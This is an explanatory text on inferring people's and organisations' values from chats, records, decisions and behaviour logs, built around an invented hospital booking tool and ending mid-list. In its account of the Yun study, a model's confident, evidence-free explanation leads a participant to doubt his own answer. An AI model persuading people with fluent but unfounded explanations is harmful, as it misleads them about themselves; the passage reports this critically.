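An interviewer can steer the conversation towards what matters to someone, whereas in casual chat people talk about things like dinner or a bad day at work. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) tested how much a model could infer about people's values from casual chat. Twenty people (average age 23) chatted with a bot called Day, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and played a curious friend. Day's instructions didn't mention values. The participants sent an average of 159 messages over about 24 days.

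Participants also completed a 57-item Schwartz questionnaire, with three items for each of the 19 values and answers from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). A model then predicted each person's answers from the chats.

The model's scores for the values correlated at about 0.58 with the participants' own. They matched exactly in 30.1 percent of cases and came within one point in 63.6 percent. On a six-point scale, two sets of random answers would match exactly 17 percent of the time and come within one point 44 percent of the time. Real answers tend to cluster, so guessing 4 or 5 every time might do better than random. The model clearly learned something from the chats, but the within-one-point figure makes it seem more accurate than it is.

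The model's accuracy varied by value. It matched the participant's answer 48 percent of the time on caring for the people close to them and 46 percent on achievement, but only 14 percent on obeying rules. It generally overestimated how much people valued independence and underestimated how much they valued tradition and power. For independence of thought, 75 percent of its answers were within one point of the participant's, but its weighted kappa was 0.01. Most participants had probably rated this value highly, so a model could often come within one point by predicting a high rating for everybody, without detecting any differences between them.

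Yun and colleagues also showed each participant two charts of their values, one from the questionnaire and one from the model, without saying which was which. Fifteen of the 20 thought the questionnaire chart represented them better. This test wasn't fully independent, because that chart was based on their own answers. It's more surprising that five people preferred the model's chart.

In another blind test, a model answered questions in the participant's voice, such as what responsibility the wealthy have to society. Participants rated how much each answer sounded like them, from 1 to 6. Answers based on their chats averaged between 4.8 and 5.0, depending on the type of question, and answers based on their questionnaire scores averaged between 4.5 and 4.9. But answers based on random values averaged between 3.4 and 3.7, and some participants said these were "nice" or general enough to fit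 anyone. If a patient says that a description of her values sounds like her, the hospital should remember that a generic description might have sounded fairly like her too.

### Silence and persuasive explanations

One participant had answered 5 to an item on whether it is important to him that his country is secure and stable. The model predicted 2, with the explanation that he didn't really think about the subject. He had just never mentioned it to Day. When he read the model's explanation, he began to doubt his own answer, saying, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it."

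The model treated his silence on a topic as evidence that he didn't care about it, and its fluent explanation made the error convincing. Yun and colleagues call his reaction automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement. The study can't rule out that he also learned something true about himself. But the model had no evidence about his view of national security, so its explanation gave him no reason to change his mind.

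For another participant, the model correctly predicted a 5 on the same item, even though he had never discussed national security directly. It based this on his interest in strategy games, his reading about the risks of AI and his plans for law school. He was impressed that it hadn't predicted a 6, because he had also talked about the horrors of war.

Other predictions relied on weak or misread evidence:

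- One man rated the importance of being wealthy at 5. The model predicted 2 and cited a cheap but good kebab he had eaten for lunch.
- A woman had told Day that she lives as if she were "embarrassed to exist". The model gave her a 6 for wanting never to be shamed and reported 95 percent confidence. She had given herself a 3, because she doesn't much care what others think of her.
- A man had enjoyed "psychoanalysing" the chatbot and provoking reactions from it. The model gave him a 5 for wanting power over people, where he had given himself a 2.
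- Another man rated caring for nature at 6 and had often talked about meditation, which he thought had an obvious connection with nature. The model predicted 2.

A woman who rated nature a 5 also got a 2 from the model. She saw some merit in that score, because she cares about nature but does little to help protect it. The score was arguably a fair description of her behaviour, but not of her values.

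The questionnaire contributed to the silence problem by requiring a number for every item. Van der Veek's instructions to human coders avoid this by separating "not mentioned" from "not important", and the hospital should give its model the same option. If a patient spends her whole interview talking about her brother, the team should record privacy as "not mentioned". A score of 2 out of 6 for privacy would look like a finding, and someone might later use it to justify naming her clinic in a text message.

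### Whether a questionnaire is the right yardstick

All these errors are differences between the model's answers and the participants' own, which weren't always right. Two people realised they had misread some items, and one of them said she would have answered as the model did if she had understood the question. A Korean participant thought people from her country tend to choose the middle of the scale, and that she might be more opinionated if she did it again. Another woman found the item about a "secure and stable" country hard to answer because agreeing with it might make her sound like a Republican.

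People also describe themselves as they would like to be. The man who had doubted his answer about national security said his wish to be rich had "leaked" into his chats, although he had played it down when he explained his choice of a PhD. If he was right, the model was correct where it disagreed with his questionnaire, but the study counted the disagreement as an error.

Some of the 19 values were hard to measure. A person should answer the three items on independence of thought similarly, but participants' answers were barely consistent (0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency). No model could reliably predict a score that unstable. For wealth, participants treated the three items as roughly one subject, while the model gave contradictory ratings. Yun and colleagues think it may have distinguished between being rich, having the power that money brings, and showing off expensive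 things. The questionnaire combines the three items into one score, so the model would score lower for making this reasonable distinction.

The chats are not necessarily the better source, because people told Day about only part of their lives. One participant pointed out that anyone who keeps hearing about her job will form an impression based on it. Several participants also changed their view of an item after reading the model's reasoning, which may have corrected a misunderstanding or persuaded them to abandon a sincere answer. By the end, 13 of the 20 agreed that AI can understand human values, but this is much stronger evidence that the demonstration was persuasive than that it was accurate.

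A questionnaire is a reasonable way to test a model meant to predict questionnaire scores, but the hospital wants to know whether the model found what this patient said about appointments and interpreted it correctly. Even a perfect prediction of her benevolence score wouldn't show that. Two people can code the same transcript to check whether the model missed something she said, but only she can say whether they and the model all misunderstood her.

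### Checking labels on thousands of texts

Researchers are most tempted to use models when there is too much material for anyone to read. Li and colleagues analysed 38,277 social media posts written between January 2023 and September 2025. Posts mentioning autism had an unusually strong link with identity, posts about anxiety with calmness, and posts about depression with accountability. The links between conditions and values were modest overall (0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 for the link between conditions and positive or negative feeling).

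Some of these links may come from the vocabulary. People who write about anxiety are likely to use words such as "calm", so a model could label their posts with calmness whether or not they hold it as a lasting value. A post that mentions schizophrenia may also come from a worried relative or a stranger commenting on the news, rather than from someone who has it.

To validate the model's labels, two researchers examined 162 sets from 100 posts and counted a label as correct only if both agreed with it. They report an alpha of 0.95 for values, far above the 0.389 of Kostina's experts. But Kostina's experts worked from the interviews, while Li's two researchers checked the model's answers, and it's much easier to accept "autonomy" as a reasonable label for a post than to come up with it independently. Checking the model's labels is also a poor way to find values it missed. The researchers could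 have coded the 100 posts themselves first, which would have taken a few more hours.

Another shortcut is to have a second model grade the first one's work. *Extracting Value, Value Tension, and Points of Agreement From Deliberation* (Singh, 2026), another Delft bachelor's thesis, tested this. Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B looked for values, value tensions and points of agreement in six invented discussions about public safety. Measured against a list that two human coders had agreed on, their F1 scores ranged from 0.396 to 0.576, depending on the model and the prompt. The judge, DeepSeek-R1 14B, gave every combination of model and prompt an average of at least 4.5 out of 5, and its ranking of them had almost no relation to their F1 scores. Prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning got the highest marks from the judge and the lowest F1, so the hospital could easily choose the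 worst prompt if it relied on such a judge.

The human coders in Singh's thesis also differed a lot. They found 28 items in common, plus 43 that only the first coder found and 13 that only the second found. By the same measure, their agreement was 0.5. After discussion, they kept all 28 shared items, 37 of the first coder's other items and 3 of the second's. Against a final list of those 68 items, the first coder would score about 0.94 and the second about 0.57, roughly the best model's score. A claim that a model codes as well as a person therefore depends heavily on which person it is compared with. Neither coder was an expert in this field, and the first may just have been more thorough or more persuasive.

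Value tensions were the hardest to find. Singh developed the prompts on British parliamentary debates with another model, Llama 3.1 8B, and in the last round only one in eight of the tensions it proposed was correct. The model kept labeling one speaker's weighing of two options as a value tension, which was counted as an error. In VSD, a conflict within one person can also be a value tension, so some of these labels might be correct. The woman in the hospital example may want treatment as soon as possible but also refuse to leave her brother with a stranger. She keeps turning down appointments she needs because of this conflict, and a hospital that looked only for disagreements between patients would miss it.

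## Inferring an organisation's values from its records and decisions

The hospital has its own priorities besides those of its patients. Its written policy is that a free slot goes to whoever has waited longest. Before it bought the tool, booking staff filled cancelled slots by phone, and nobody checked whether they followed the policy. If engineers train the tool on those old bookings, it will learn what the staff did, whether or not that matched the policy.

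### Stated values and actual priorities

An organisation's espoused values are the ones it says it holds, while its enacted values are the priorities its decisions follow. In 1974, the organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön drew a similar distinction for individuals. People asked how they would act in a situation usually answer with their "espoused theory", the one they believe in and tell others about, but their "theory-in-use" governs what they actually do. *Chris Argyris*, a profile on the education site infed, explains that theories-in-use tend to be tacit, and quotes a comparison with the grammar people use when they speak. Gall quotes another point from the same passage, that the two theories may or may not be compatible.

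A gap between the values people state and the decisions they make isn't proof of dishonesty. A booking clerk could sincerely say that she gives priority to the patients who have waited longest, yet not notice that she passes over those who have missed appointments.

An organisation's decisions can differ greatly from its stated policy. A Dutch academic hospital introduced urgency scores from A to K for planned surgery, each with a recommended time frame, to make waiting times more consistent. For *They Are Not Going to Be Happy*, Mos, de Graaff and colleagues (2026) interviewed six physicians there and watched eight planners work for 18 hours. The planners could see the scores, but they chose patients mainly by whether a bed would be free afterwards and whether the operation fitted the available time. Patients who needed long operations tended to wait longer, even when their scores were high.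 One planner said that someone whose surgery had been cancelled several times went ahead of a more urgent patient. Another said that planners often scheduled "frequent callers" sooner to be done with them.

Putting patients who have been cancelled repeatedly first seems fair, but rewarding people who phone a lot favours those with the time and confidence to do it. Neither habit is in the official scheme. The study is small, and the researchers picked three of the four departments because their patients waited longer than planned, so other departments may follow the scores more closely.

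Observing planners at work gives a detailed picture, but only of the days observed. Researchers have also tried to infer an organisation's values from material it already has, by analysing either what its members say and write or its past decisions.

### A culture score from earnings calls

Most work on text concerns companies, because they produce so much of it. Li, Mai and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Corporate Culture Using Machine Learning*, used 209,480 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss their company's results with investment analysts. They scored each company on innovation, integrity, quality, respect and teamwork, the values an earlier study found most often on large US companies' websites.

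Counting the word "teamwork" would miss an executive who talks about collaboration instead. The researchers therefore used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. In a 2018 draft, Li, Mai and colleagues illustrate the idea with made-up counts of five neighbouring words:

| | share | fruitful | joint | oversight | proper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
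| collective | 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| partnership | 3 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| governance | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 9 |

"Collective" and "partnership" keep similar company, so they probably have related meanings. Cosine similarity measures this. For two rows of numbers a and b, it is:

cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

The length of a row is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For "collective" and "partnership", the result is 77 / (8.19 × 9.70), or 0.97. For "collective" and "governance", it is 14 / (8.19 × 13.49), or 0.13.

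The real model gave every word 100 numbers, which a neural network learned from the transcripts. The researchers then built a dictionary for each value:

1. They started with seed words, such as "collaboration" and "cooperation" for teamwork.
2. They found the 20 words closest to each seed, and the 20 closest to each of those.
3. They kept up to 500 words that were closest to the average of the seeds.
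4. They dropped very common words, and deleted another 340 of 2,244 by hand because these were too broad, specific to one industry or misspelt.

A company's score for teamwork is the number of teamwork words in its calls divided by the total number of words. The researchers counted only the question-and-answer part of each call, because executives script it less and find it harder to polish.

They checked the scores against facts about the companies. In the draft, companies with high innovation scores had more patents and spent more on research. Companies with high integrity scores were less likely to restate their accounts later or to backdate their executives' share options. High teamwork scores were generally associated with employee involvement and a place on *Fortune*'s list of the best companies to work for. The dictionaries also did better on these tests than simple counts of the seed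 words.

The score for respect did worse. It was linked to a rating of each company's record on diversity, but the link disappeared once the researchers took the other four scores into account. Innovation, integrity and teamwork were mostly still linked to diversity, so the words for respect apparently added little information beyond the other scores.

With tens of thousands of observations, even a weak link can be statistically significant, so these tests can't show how far to trust a single company's score. A word count also doesn't capture what the speaker is saying. For example, an executive who admits that collaboration between two departments has broken down raises the company's teamwork score.

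### Official values and employees' accounts

Employees are better placed than analysts to say whether colleagues cooperate. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?* (2020), Sull and colleagues compared the official values of more than 500 large organisations with 1.2 million employee reviews on Glassdoor.

They gave each official value less weight the more values a company listed. Innovation counted for 25 percent at Charles Schwab, which listed four values, and 5 percent at Quicken Loans, which listed 19. They then ranked companies within each industry. To measure employees' views, they calculated how many of the reviewers who mentioned a value spoke about it positively.

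They found no correlation between the two. The links were very weak for all nine values they tested, and negative for collaboration, customer orientation, execution and diversity. The design team can therefore learn almost nothing about how a hospital's clerks fill a free slot from the words "patients first" on its website.

The official lists may still be sincere. A company may announce that it values collaboration because its departments don't cooperate and its leaders want them to. The reviews also measure something slightly different from priorities, since a company can care a great deal about its customers and still serve them badly. And people choose whether to post a review, so those who do may be unusually happy or angry.

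Executives' unscripted answers on earnings calls did not consistently match employees' experience in *An empirical investigation of corporate culture and productivity using textual analysis approach* (Noparumpa, Saengchote and Wannakrairoj, 2026), which compared the earnings-call scores with the same kind of Glassdoor data for 106 companies. The correlation between the scores and how positively employees wrote was 0.28 for innovation, −0.16 for integrity (not statistically significant) and −0.34 for teamwork. Employees tended to write less positively about teamwork at companies whose executives talked about it more.

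The researchers chose companies from the top and bottom of the employee rankings, which usually makes correlations look stronger than they are across all companies, so the 0.28 for innovation may be too high. The researchers suggest that large, complex companies emphasise collaboration when they speak to investors. Alternatively, executives may use words like "partnership" about deals with other companies, while employees write about the people they work with. In either case, a team that read only the calls would get the wrong idea about teamwork.

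### Language models as readers of company text

A language model can use the whole passage instead of counting words. Li, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Corporate Culture Using Generative AI*, applied one to analysts' reports, earnings calls and employee reviews. The model, GPT-4o mini, classified each passage about culture by tone and as one of six types, then listed the causes and effects the writer attributed to the culture. It had to support each cause and effect with a quotation or reasons, and was allowed to list none.

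In a January 2025 version of the paper, Li, Mai and colleagues compare the model's answers with their own hand labels for 200 passages. The model correctly identified the type of culture in 98.5 percent of the passages, its causes in 84 percent and its effects in 91 percent. Two other models of similar cost did somewhat worse, especially on causes and effects.

This accuracy concerns only what a passage says, and different groups said different things about the same companies. Managers and analysts discussed innovation, collaboration and performance most, while employees' reviews focused mainly on collaboration. Managers mainly attributed changes in culture to business strategy, while employees attributed them to the managers. Even if a model summarised each source perfectly, the hospital would still have to decide whose account to use.

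Scoring how strongly a text expresses a value is also harder than naming the value. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026) compared how seven models from different developers scored the same 1,946 earnings calls, using the same definitions and scales. If two models rank the calls identically, their rank correlation is 1. The average correlation between models across thirteen measures was 0.52. The models' scores agreed fairly well for innovation (0.76) but poorly for integrity (0.32).

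The models did even worse on a precise task, which suggests that the vagueness of "integrity" was not the only problem. The researchers told them to count specific words, such as names, dates and sums of money, and divide by the length of the text, and the correlation was 0.23. This may be partly because language models are poor at counting words in long texts, in which case an ordinary program would count better. The models' stated confidence was no help either, since they agreed no more often when both reported high confidence.

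The choice of model also changed the researchers' conclusions. For some measures, the link to the company's share price after the call was positive with one model and negative with another. Averaging the scores from all seven models made the ranking of calls acceptably stable for ten of the thirteen measures, but made the scores themselves acceptably stable for only five. Newer models disagreed less, but they still differed substantially.

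Suppose the hospital has a model rate the minutes of its board meetings for "fairness" and gets 7 out of 10. Another model might give the same minutes a 4, so the team shouldn't report the 7 as a fact about the hospital. It could reasonably use several models to find the meetings where fairness came up, and then read those minutes itself.

### Recovering priorities from past decisions

Policy capturing infers values from decisions rather than words. An analyst collects many past decisions, lists the facts the decision-maker knew in each case, and uses regression to estimate how much weight each fact carried. Joe Ward recalled that the term came out of informal discussions at a US Air Force personnel laboratory (Brunswik Society, 2022).

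In an invented example, the hospital has records of 1,000 cancelled slots that staff filled by phone. For each slot, the records include the patient who got it and the others who were on the list that day, with the weeks each had waited and the appointments each had missed. The analyst fits a model in which every patient has a score:

score = 0.05 × weeks waited − 0.7 × missed appointments

The difference between two patients' scores is the log-odds that staff choose the first over the second. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and log-odds are their natural logarithm. Each extra week of waiting multiplies a patient's odds of being chosen by e^0.05, or about 1.05. Each missed appointment multiplies them by e^−0.7, roughly halving them.

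Dividing one weight by the other turns them into something easier to discuss:

0.7 / 0.05 = 14

One missed appointment cancels 14 weeks of waiting. A patient who has waited 30 weeks and missed one appointment scores 0.8, while a patient who has waited 20 weeks and missed none scores 1.0, so staff choose the first patient about 45 percent of the time. Under the written policy, they would choose the first patient every time.

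Given the weight on waiting time, the model predicts that staff choosing between two patients who have never missed an appointment will pick the one who has waited ten weeks longer only 62 percent of the time. If staff had followed the policy strictly, waiting time would have predicted every choice. Something other than waiting and missed appointments must be affecting many of these decisions.

The analyst should keep the weights in their original units, weeks and appointments. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* argues that these raw weights are the best measure of a fact's importance because they don't depend on how the facts are correlated with one another. This matters here because patients who have waited longer have also had more time to miss appointments. Correlation still makes the estimates less precise, and a ratio of two uncertain numbers can be very uncertain.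 If the standard errors were 0.01 for waiting and 0.15 for missed appointments (also invented, and assuming independent errors), the true ratio could plausibly be between about 7 and 26 weeks.

The figure of 14 weeks also assumes that staff weigh waiting time against missed appointments. They might instead have a cut-off, such as never phoning anyone who has missed two appointments, however long the wait. The regression would represent this rule as an average penalty that no member of staff applies. A table of how often staff chose patients with no, one, two or three missed appointments would show a sudden drop at two.

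Asking staff for their weights would be quicker than inferring them, and it isn't always worse. Slaughter, Richard and Martin (2006), in *Comparing the Efficacy of Policy-Capturing Weights and Direct Estimates*, obtained people's preferences among features of a job either by policy capturing or by asking them directly, and had them choose between hypothetical job offers three weeks later. The captured weights predicted the choices better if the researchers assumed that people don't let a strength in one feature make up for a weakness in another, and the directly stated weights predicted better if they assumed that people do.

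### Other explanations for the same weights

Staff could have produced these weights without ever thinking about missed appointments, so the weights alone don't show that the hospital punishes patients for missing them. The team would need different evidence to test each way the weights could have arisen. All the details in the table are invented.

| Possible explanation | How it could produce the −0.7 | Evidence that would support it |
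|---|---|---|
| Software sort order | The booking screen puts patients with a missed appointment on its second page, and staff phone the first suitable person they see | The penalty disappears between patients on the same page, or changes on the day an update changed the order |
| An omitted variable | Patients who have missed appointments answer the phone less often, so staff try them and move on | Call records show that staff phoned them in turn, and the penalty shrinks among patients who answered |
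| A few staff making most decisions | Two clerks filled 700 of the slots and strongly avoid these patients, while the others ignore missed appointments | Separate regressions for each clerk give very different weights |
| A legal or contractual rule | A regulation requires staff to send patients who miss an appointment back to their GP for a new referral | The penalty begins when the rule takes effect and is absent from clinics the rule doesn't cover |

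The Dutch study makes the first two explanations easy to believe. A planner once sorted the list by urgency and then by application date, scanned it from the top for someone whose operation would fit a 60-minute gap, and chose a patient from around the middle. A regression that included urgency and waiting time but not the length of the operation would make that choice look arbitrary, or attribute it to some other difference between this patient and those higher up the list.

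Adding more variables to the regression can also mislead. Suppose staff phone patients up to three times if they have never missed an appointment, but only once if they have. Patients with missed appointments will then seem harder to reach, and adding "answered the phone" to the regression will shrink the estimated penalty for missed appointments, even though the staff's own behaviour caused the difference in answer rates. To detect this, the team needs to know how many times staff tried to call each patient.

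Several explanations may be true at once, and they call for different remedies. The hospital can fix a sort order in an afternoon, but retraining its clerks won't change a regulation. If two clerks account for the penalty, it makes little sense to call it the hospital's value, although it still affected most of the patients.

The team could also run a small experiment with made-up cases, which have a long history in policy capturing. Every clerk would see the same set of, say, 40 pairs of imaginary patients, with waiting time and missed appointments varied independently and each pair shown in random order. There would be no booking screen or unanswered phone to influence the choice. If the penalty remained, the first two explanations would look much weaker. If it vanished, the result would be harder to interpret, because clerks who know they are being studied may follow the written policy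 more carefully than usual, in which case the experiment would have captured their espoused theory.

### Whose values the records contain

A hospital's records may reflect the values of the people who wrote them rather than values that everyone there shares. Li, Mai and colleagues chose earnings calls partly because executives do most of the talking and, in one survey, more than half of top executives named the current chief executive as the main influence on their company's culture. Such calls are a sensible source for what leaders consider important, but a poor one for what a nurse or a night porter considers important. *Set in Stone* (2026), which uses the same scores to study how culture lasts, distinguishes the values that prevail within a company from the preferences of individual insiders. A design team should make the same distinction before it attributes a value to the whole organisation.

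In the hospital, managers write the policy and the board minutes, while clerks write the booking notes. Patients appear mainly in other people's words. Mos and colleagues watched one Dutch planner open the notes of a patient who had twice cancelled surgery "with a pretext". The planner considered labelling the patient "not plannable" and removing them from the list. A person or model reading the notes later would find the label but not the patient's side. For the woman who looks after her brother, such a label would make her duty to him look like a fault in her character.

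People also write records after they have decided. Mos and colleagues found that when staff based decisions on sympathy or irritation, they later justified them with formal or clinical criteria. In one case, a patient phoned in pain, and the planner replied that pain doesn't speed things up. The planner then noticed an opening, booked the patient and recorded the pain in the file. A model that read the file might infer that the hospital prioritises people in pain. It couldn't tell whether another patient in equal pain who hadn't phoned was still waiting.

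Even the seemingly objective data in the regression depend on somebody's judgement. One Dutch physician said the urgency codes almost never fit and that "usually, I just select 6 weeks". A "missed appointment" in the invented hospital might mean that the patient forgot, or that the letter went to an old address. If clerks record both the same way, the −0.7 partly penalises patients for the hospital's own mistakes.

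Combining sources helps because they have different authors. The team could compare the written policy, the captured weights, the clerks' explanations and patients' complaints, and ask about any conflicts. But patients who don't know they were passed over won't complain about it, so agreement among all four sources wouldn't show that those patients had been treated fairly.

### When a system learns from past decisions

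In their 2018 draft, Li, Mai and colleagues observe that machine learning can learn only from historical data or from rules that people supply. They mention an algorithm for selecting company directors that learned from how companies had chosen directors in the past. If the hospital trains its tool to predict whom the clerks would have phoned, the tool will also learn the penalty for missed appointments, even if nobody has approved it. The more accurately the tool predicts the clerks' choices, the more closely it will reproduce the penalty.

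Training can also make the penalty harsher. When the clerks chose between a patient who had waited 30 weeks and missed one appointment and a patient who had waited 20 weeks and missed none, they chose the first about 45 percent of the time. A tool that always offers the slot to the patient with the higher score would never choose the first.

The clerks' habits could also change. A clerk might hear why someone missed an appointment and disregard the absence, or a new manager might ask why certain patients never seem to get a call. Once the tool chooses the patients, these occasions become rarer, and it applies the penalty to every slot in every clinic. If the hospital later retrains the tool on the tool's recent choices, the new records will contain the penalty too. An analyst who reran the regression would find at least as strong a pattern and could mistake it for confirmation of the first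 result.

Deleting missed appointments from the training data might not help, just as deleting ethnicity and postcodes might not have removed the bias from the imagined tax office's network. The team would have to test the finished tool by comparing what it offers patients who have missed appointments with what it offers patients who have waited just as long but haven't missed any.

The captured weights are most useful before training, when the team can still translate them into a sentence that anyone can dispute, such as "One missed appointment sets a patient back 14 weeks." Whether to keep that rule is a moral decision, which should be recorded with the other requirements, along with the name of someone responsible for it. If the hospital rejects the rule, the engineers can program the longest-wait rule directly and use the old decisions only to find out what else the clerks knew, such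 as which patients need an interpreter or can't come without transport.

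## Inferring users' values from behaviour logs

Once the tool is running, it will also log how patients respond to its offers and how quickly. Before anyone analyses this log to find out what patients value, the team has to check whether the law allows it.

### Permission to make the inference

Suppose the hospital is in the European Union. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, allows organisations to process such data only on the grounds it lists. The Court of Justice of the European Union stressed this in a 2022 judgment, C-184/20, and added that an organisation may use only the data it needs for its purpose. The hospital collected its log to fill cancelled appointments. Finding out what patients care about is a different purpose, and the hospital can't assume it may use the log for that just because it already holds the data.

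Under the same judgment, processing isn't necessary if a less intrusive method would reasonably work just as well. The hospital could ask patients which times they can't manage, so it would struggle to argue that it needs to infer their family duties from their refusals. A public hospital also couldn't easily argue that asking costs too much, because the Court held that a public authority's lack of resources doesn't justify interfering with people's rights.

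Article 9 of the GDPR gives some data stronger protection. It prohibits processing data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Case C-184/20 concerned data that reveal such things only indirectly. A Lithuanian law required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. A declaration could name the person's partner, and readers could deduce the person's sexual orientation from the name. The Court ruled that publishing such data counts as processing specially protected data.

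The formal ruling covers only sexual orientation, but the Court reasoned more broadly that data which indirectly reveal sensitive information can't fall outside the stronger protection. If a model infers that a patient refuses Friday evening slots because she keeps the Sabbath, it has very probably produced protected data. A preference for afternoons probably isn't protected in itself. A high score for tradition on the Schwartz list is a less clear case, because the judgment doesn't settle whether it reveals a philosophical belief.

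This uncertainty matters less for the hospital than for a shop, because an appointment offer from a cardiology clinic already reveals something about the patient's health. The inference can also expose someone who isn't a patient. If the model infers that a woman refuses early slots because of her disabled brother, the hospital then holds health data about him.

The GDPR may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Brandstätter (2025) reported in *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched* that the final proposal did not change the definition of specially protected data. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. That position adds safeguards to a proposed exception that would let organisations process sensitive data to develop and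 operate AI systems, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

Another provision would presume that companies using or training AI have a legitimate interest in processing personal data. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that the privacy group noyb objects because this would permit processing based on the technology involved, whatever the purpose. If noyb is right, it would matter much less that the hospital collected its log only to fill appointments.

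Accounts of the Council's text differ on whether it narrows the definition of personal data. The Paypers says it does, while the Society for Computers & Law says it keeps the definition and adds a provision on data with names replaced by codes. *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, explains that coded data could be personal for an organisation that can identify the people but not for a recipient that can't. The hospital's log would remain personal data for the hospital, but a software supplier that received a coded copy might argue that the GDPR doesn't apply to it. European Law Blog's *Outed, profiled, and unable to prove it* warns about this kind of case. None of these changes is law yet, because the European Parliament still has to adopt its own position and negotiate with the Council.

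Logs of what the clerks do are personal data too. The Court of Justice of the European Union noted that information about a named person is still personal when it comes from their work. Consent is a weak legal basis here, since a clerk may not feel free to refuse her manager. The GDPR also lets member states add their own rules for employment, which the team would have to check.

Employees can also demand to see the data an employer holds about them. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes how six Uber drivers used this right to ask how the company's systems matched, priced and rated them. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court ordered Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, to disclose specified data and meaningful information about some automated decisions. A study for the European Trade Union Institute argues that the Omnibus would make such cases harder to win,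 because an employer could resist a request by claiming that the worker only wanted evidence for a dispute. A clerk might then have trouble finding out that a model had rated them "low on benevolence".

### Choices as rankings

The simplest method is revealed preference, which the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938. If someone picks one option when another is available, the analyst concludes that she prefers the first. Her choices are consistent only if she never picks the second when the first is available.

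Suppose a patient refuses a slot on Tuesday at eight and, two weeks later, accepts one on Thursday at two. On the first occasion she chose to keep waiting rather than come on Tuesday, and on the second she chose Thursday over waiting. Together, these choices give a ranking:

Thursday at two > keep waiting > Tuesday at eight

The tool never offered her both slots at once, so the ranking depends on the assumption that "keep waiting" was equally attractive both times. If her pain had got worse in those two weeks, she might have accepted eight o'clock as well.

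The designer has to make other assumptions to get any ranking. An unanswered message could be a refusal, or the patient's phone could have been off. A patient with no early bus may not have had a choice. Even if the designer gets all this right, the result is a list of preferences between appointments, with no measure of their strength and no information about the brother.

### Working back to a reward

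A refusal can also be part of a plan. A patient may turn down an early slot because she expects a better one soon. A method that treats each choice separately can't represent this, but inverse reinforcement learning can. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward, which is a number for how good each outcome is, and an algorithm looks for the behaviour that produces the most reward over time. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward that would make it optimal. The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for this in 2000.

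In an invented example, the tool offers a patient one slot a week. There is a 25 percent chance that it is in the afternoon, and otherwise it is early. Call the reward for an afternoon slot A, the reward for an early slot E, and the cost of each week's wait c. If she refuses every early slot, she will wait four weeks on average for an afternoon one, so refusing is worth A − 4c to her. Her refusal is optimal only if that is at least as good as accepting:

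A − 4c ≥ E, or A − E ≥ 4c

The analyst can therefore conclude that an afternoon slot is worth at least four extra weeks of waiting to her. Revealed preference could not show this much, because the conclusion sets a minimum strength for the preference in weeks of waiting, a unit the hospital can discuss.

But the figure of four weeks comes from the 25 percent share of offers that are in the afternoon. If the share were half, the same refusal would imply only two weeks. The team can count how often the tool offers afternoon slots, but the calculation depends on how often the patient expects them, which isn't in the log. She may think that afternoon slots come up all the time, and she may not know that the tool stops offering early slots after two refusals.

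People don't always act optimally either. Many versions of the method therefore assume that a person is more likely to pick better options, with the probability of each proportional to e^(β × value), the same kind of formula as the one for the clerks' decisions. When β is zero, choices are random, and the larger it is, the more reliably people choose what is best for them. If the designer sets β too high, the model treats a slip of the thumb as something the patient wanted.

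The designer also chooses which features the reward can contain. If these include time of day and weeks waited but nothing about family, the model will attribute the woman's refusals to a dislike of mornings. It might still predict her refusals very well until her family situation changes, for example when her sister comes to stay.

### Value as something nobody observes

Latent-value models separate behaviour from value by treating whether someone values an item as a hidden fact and each behaviour as evidence about it. "Value" has a narrower meaning here than in VSD. A patient values an offer if she is glad to have it, which is closer to a preference than to a commitment such as caring for her brother.

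Suppose the team believes there is a 0.6 probability that a patient values a given offer. Patients accept within five minutes half the time if they value an offer, and a fifth of the time if they don't (all figures are invented). When a patient accepts within five minutes, Bayes' rule gives:

(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.30 / 0.38 ≈ 0.79

The quick acceptance raises the probability from 0.6 to about 0.79. If fear of losing their place leads many patients to accept offers they don't want, the 0.2 might be 0.4. The probability would then rise only to about 0.65, and the team would learn very little from the acceptance.

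The team can't count either figure from the log, because the log doesn't record which patients valued their offers. To get round this, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, propose choosing an anchor, one behaviour whose meaning the designer is willing to assume, and using it to interpret all the others.

### The anchor on Twitter

Milli, then an intern at Twitter, and her colleagues applied the method to notifications that an algorithm chose for users, such as "User A just tweeted after a long time". Their data covered every interaction that millions of users had with these notifications over three days. Users could click or open a notification, then like, share, quote or reply to the tweet, follow a link, watch a video or just linger. They could also click "See less often", which the researchers used as the anchor because they assumed that nobody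 clicks it on a notification they value.

To illustrate an anchor with invented numbers, suppose people click "See less often" on 2 percent of the notifications they open but don't value, whether or not they reply. Among opened notifications that they reply to, the rate is 0.5 percent. Since all those clicks must come from notifications people don't value, they don't value 0.5 / 2, or a quarter, of the notifications they open and reply to. The probability that a user values such a notification is therefore 0.75.

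The method requires three assumptions about the anchor:

- It carries information about value, whatever else the user has done.
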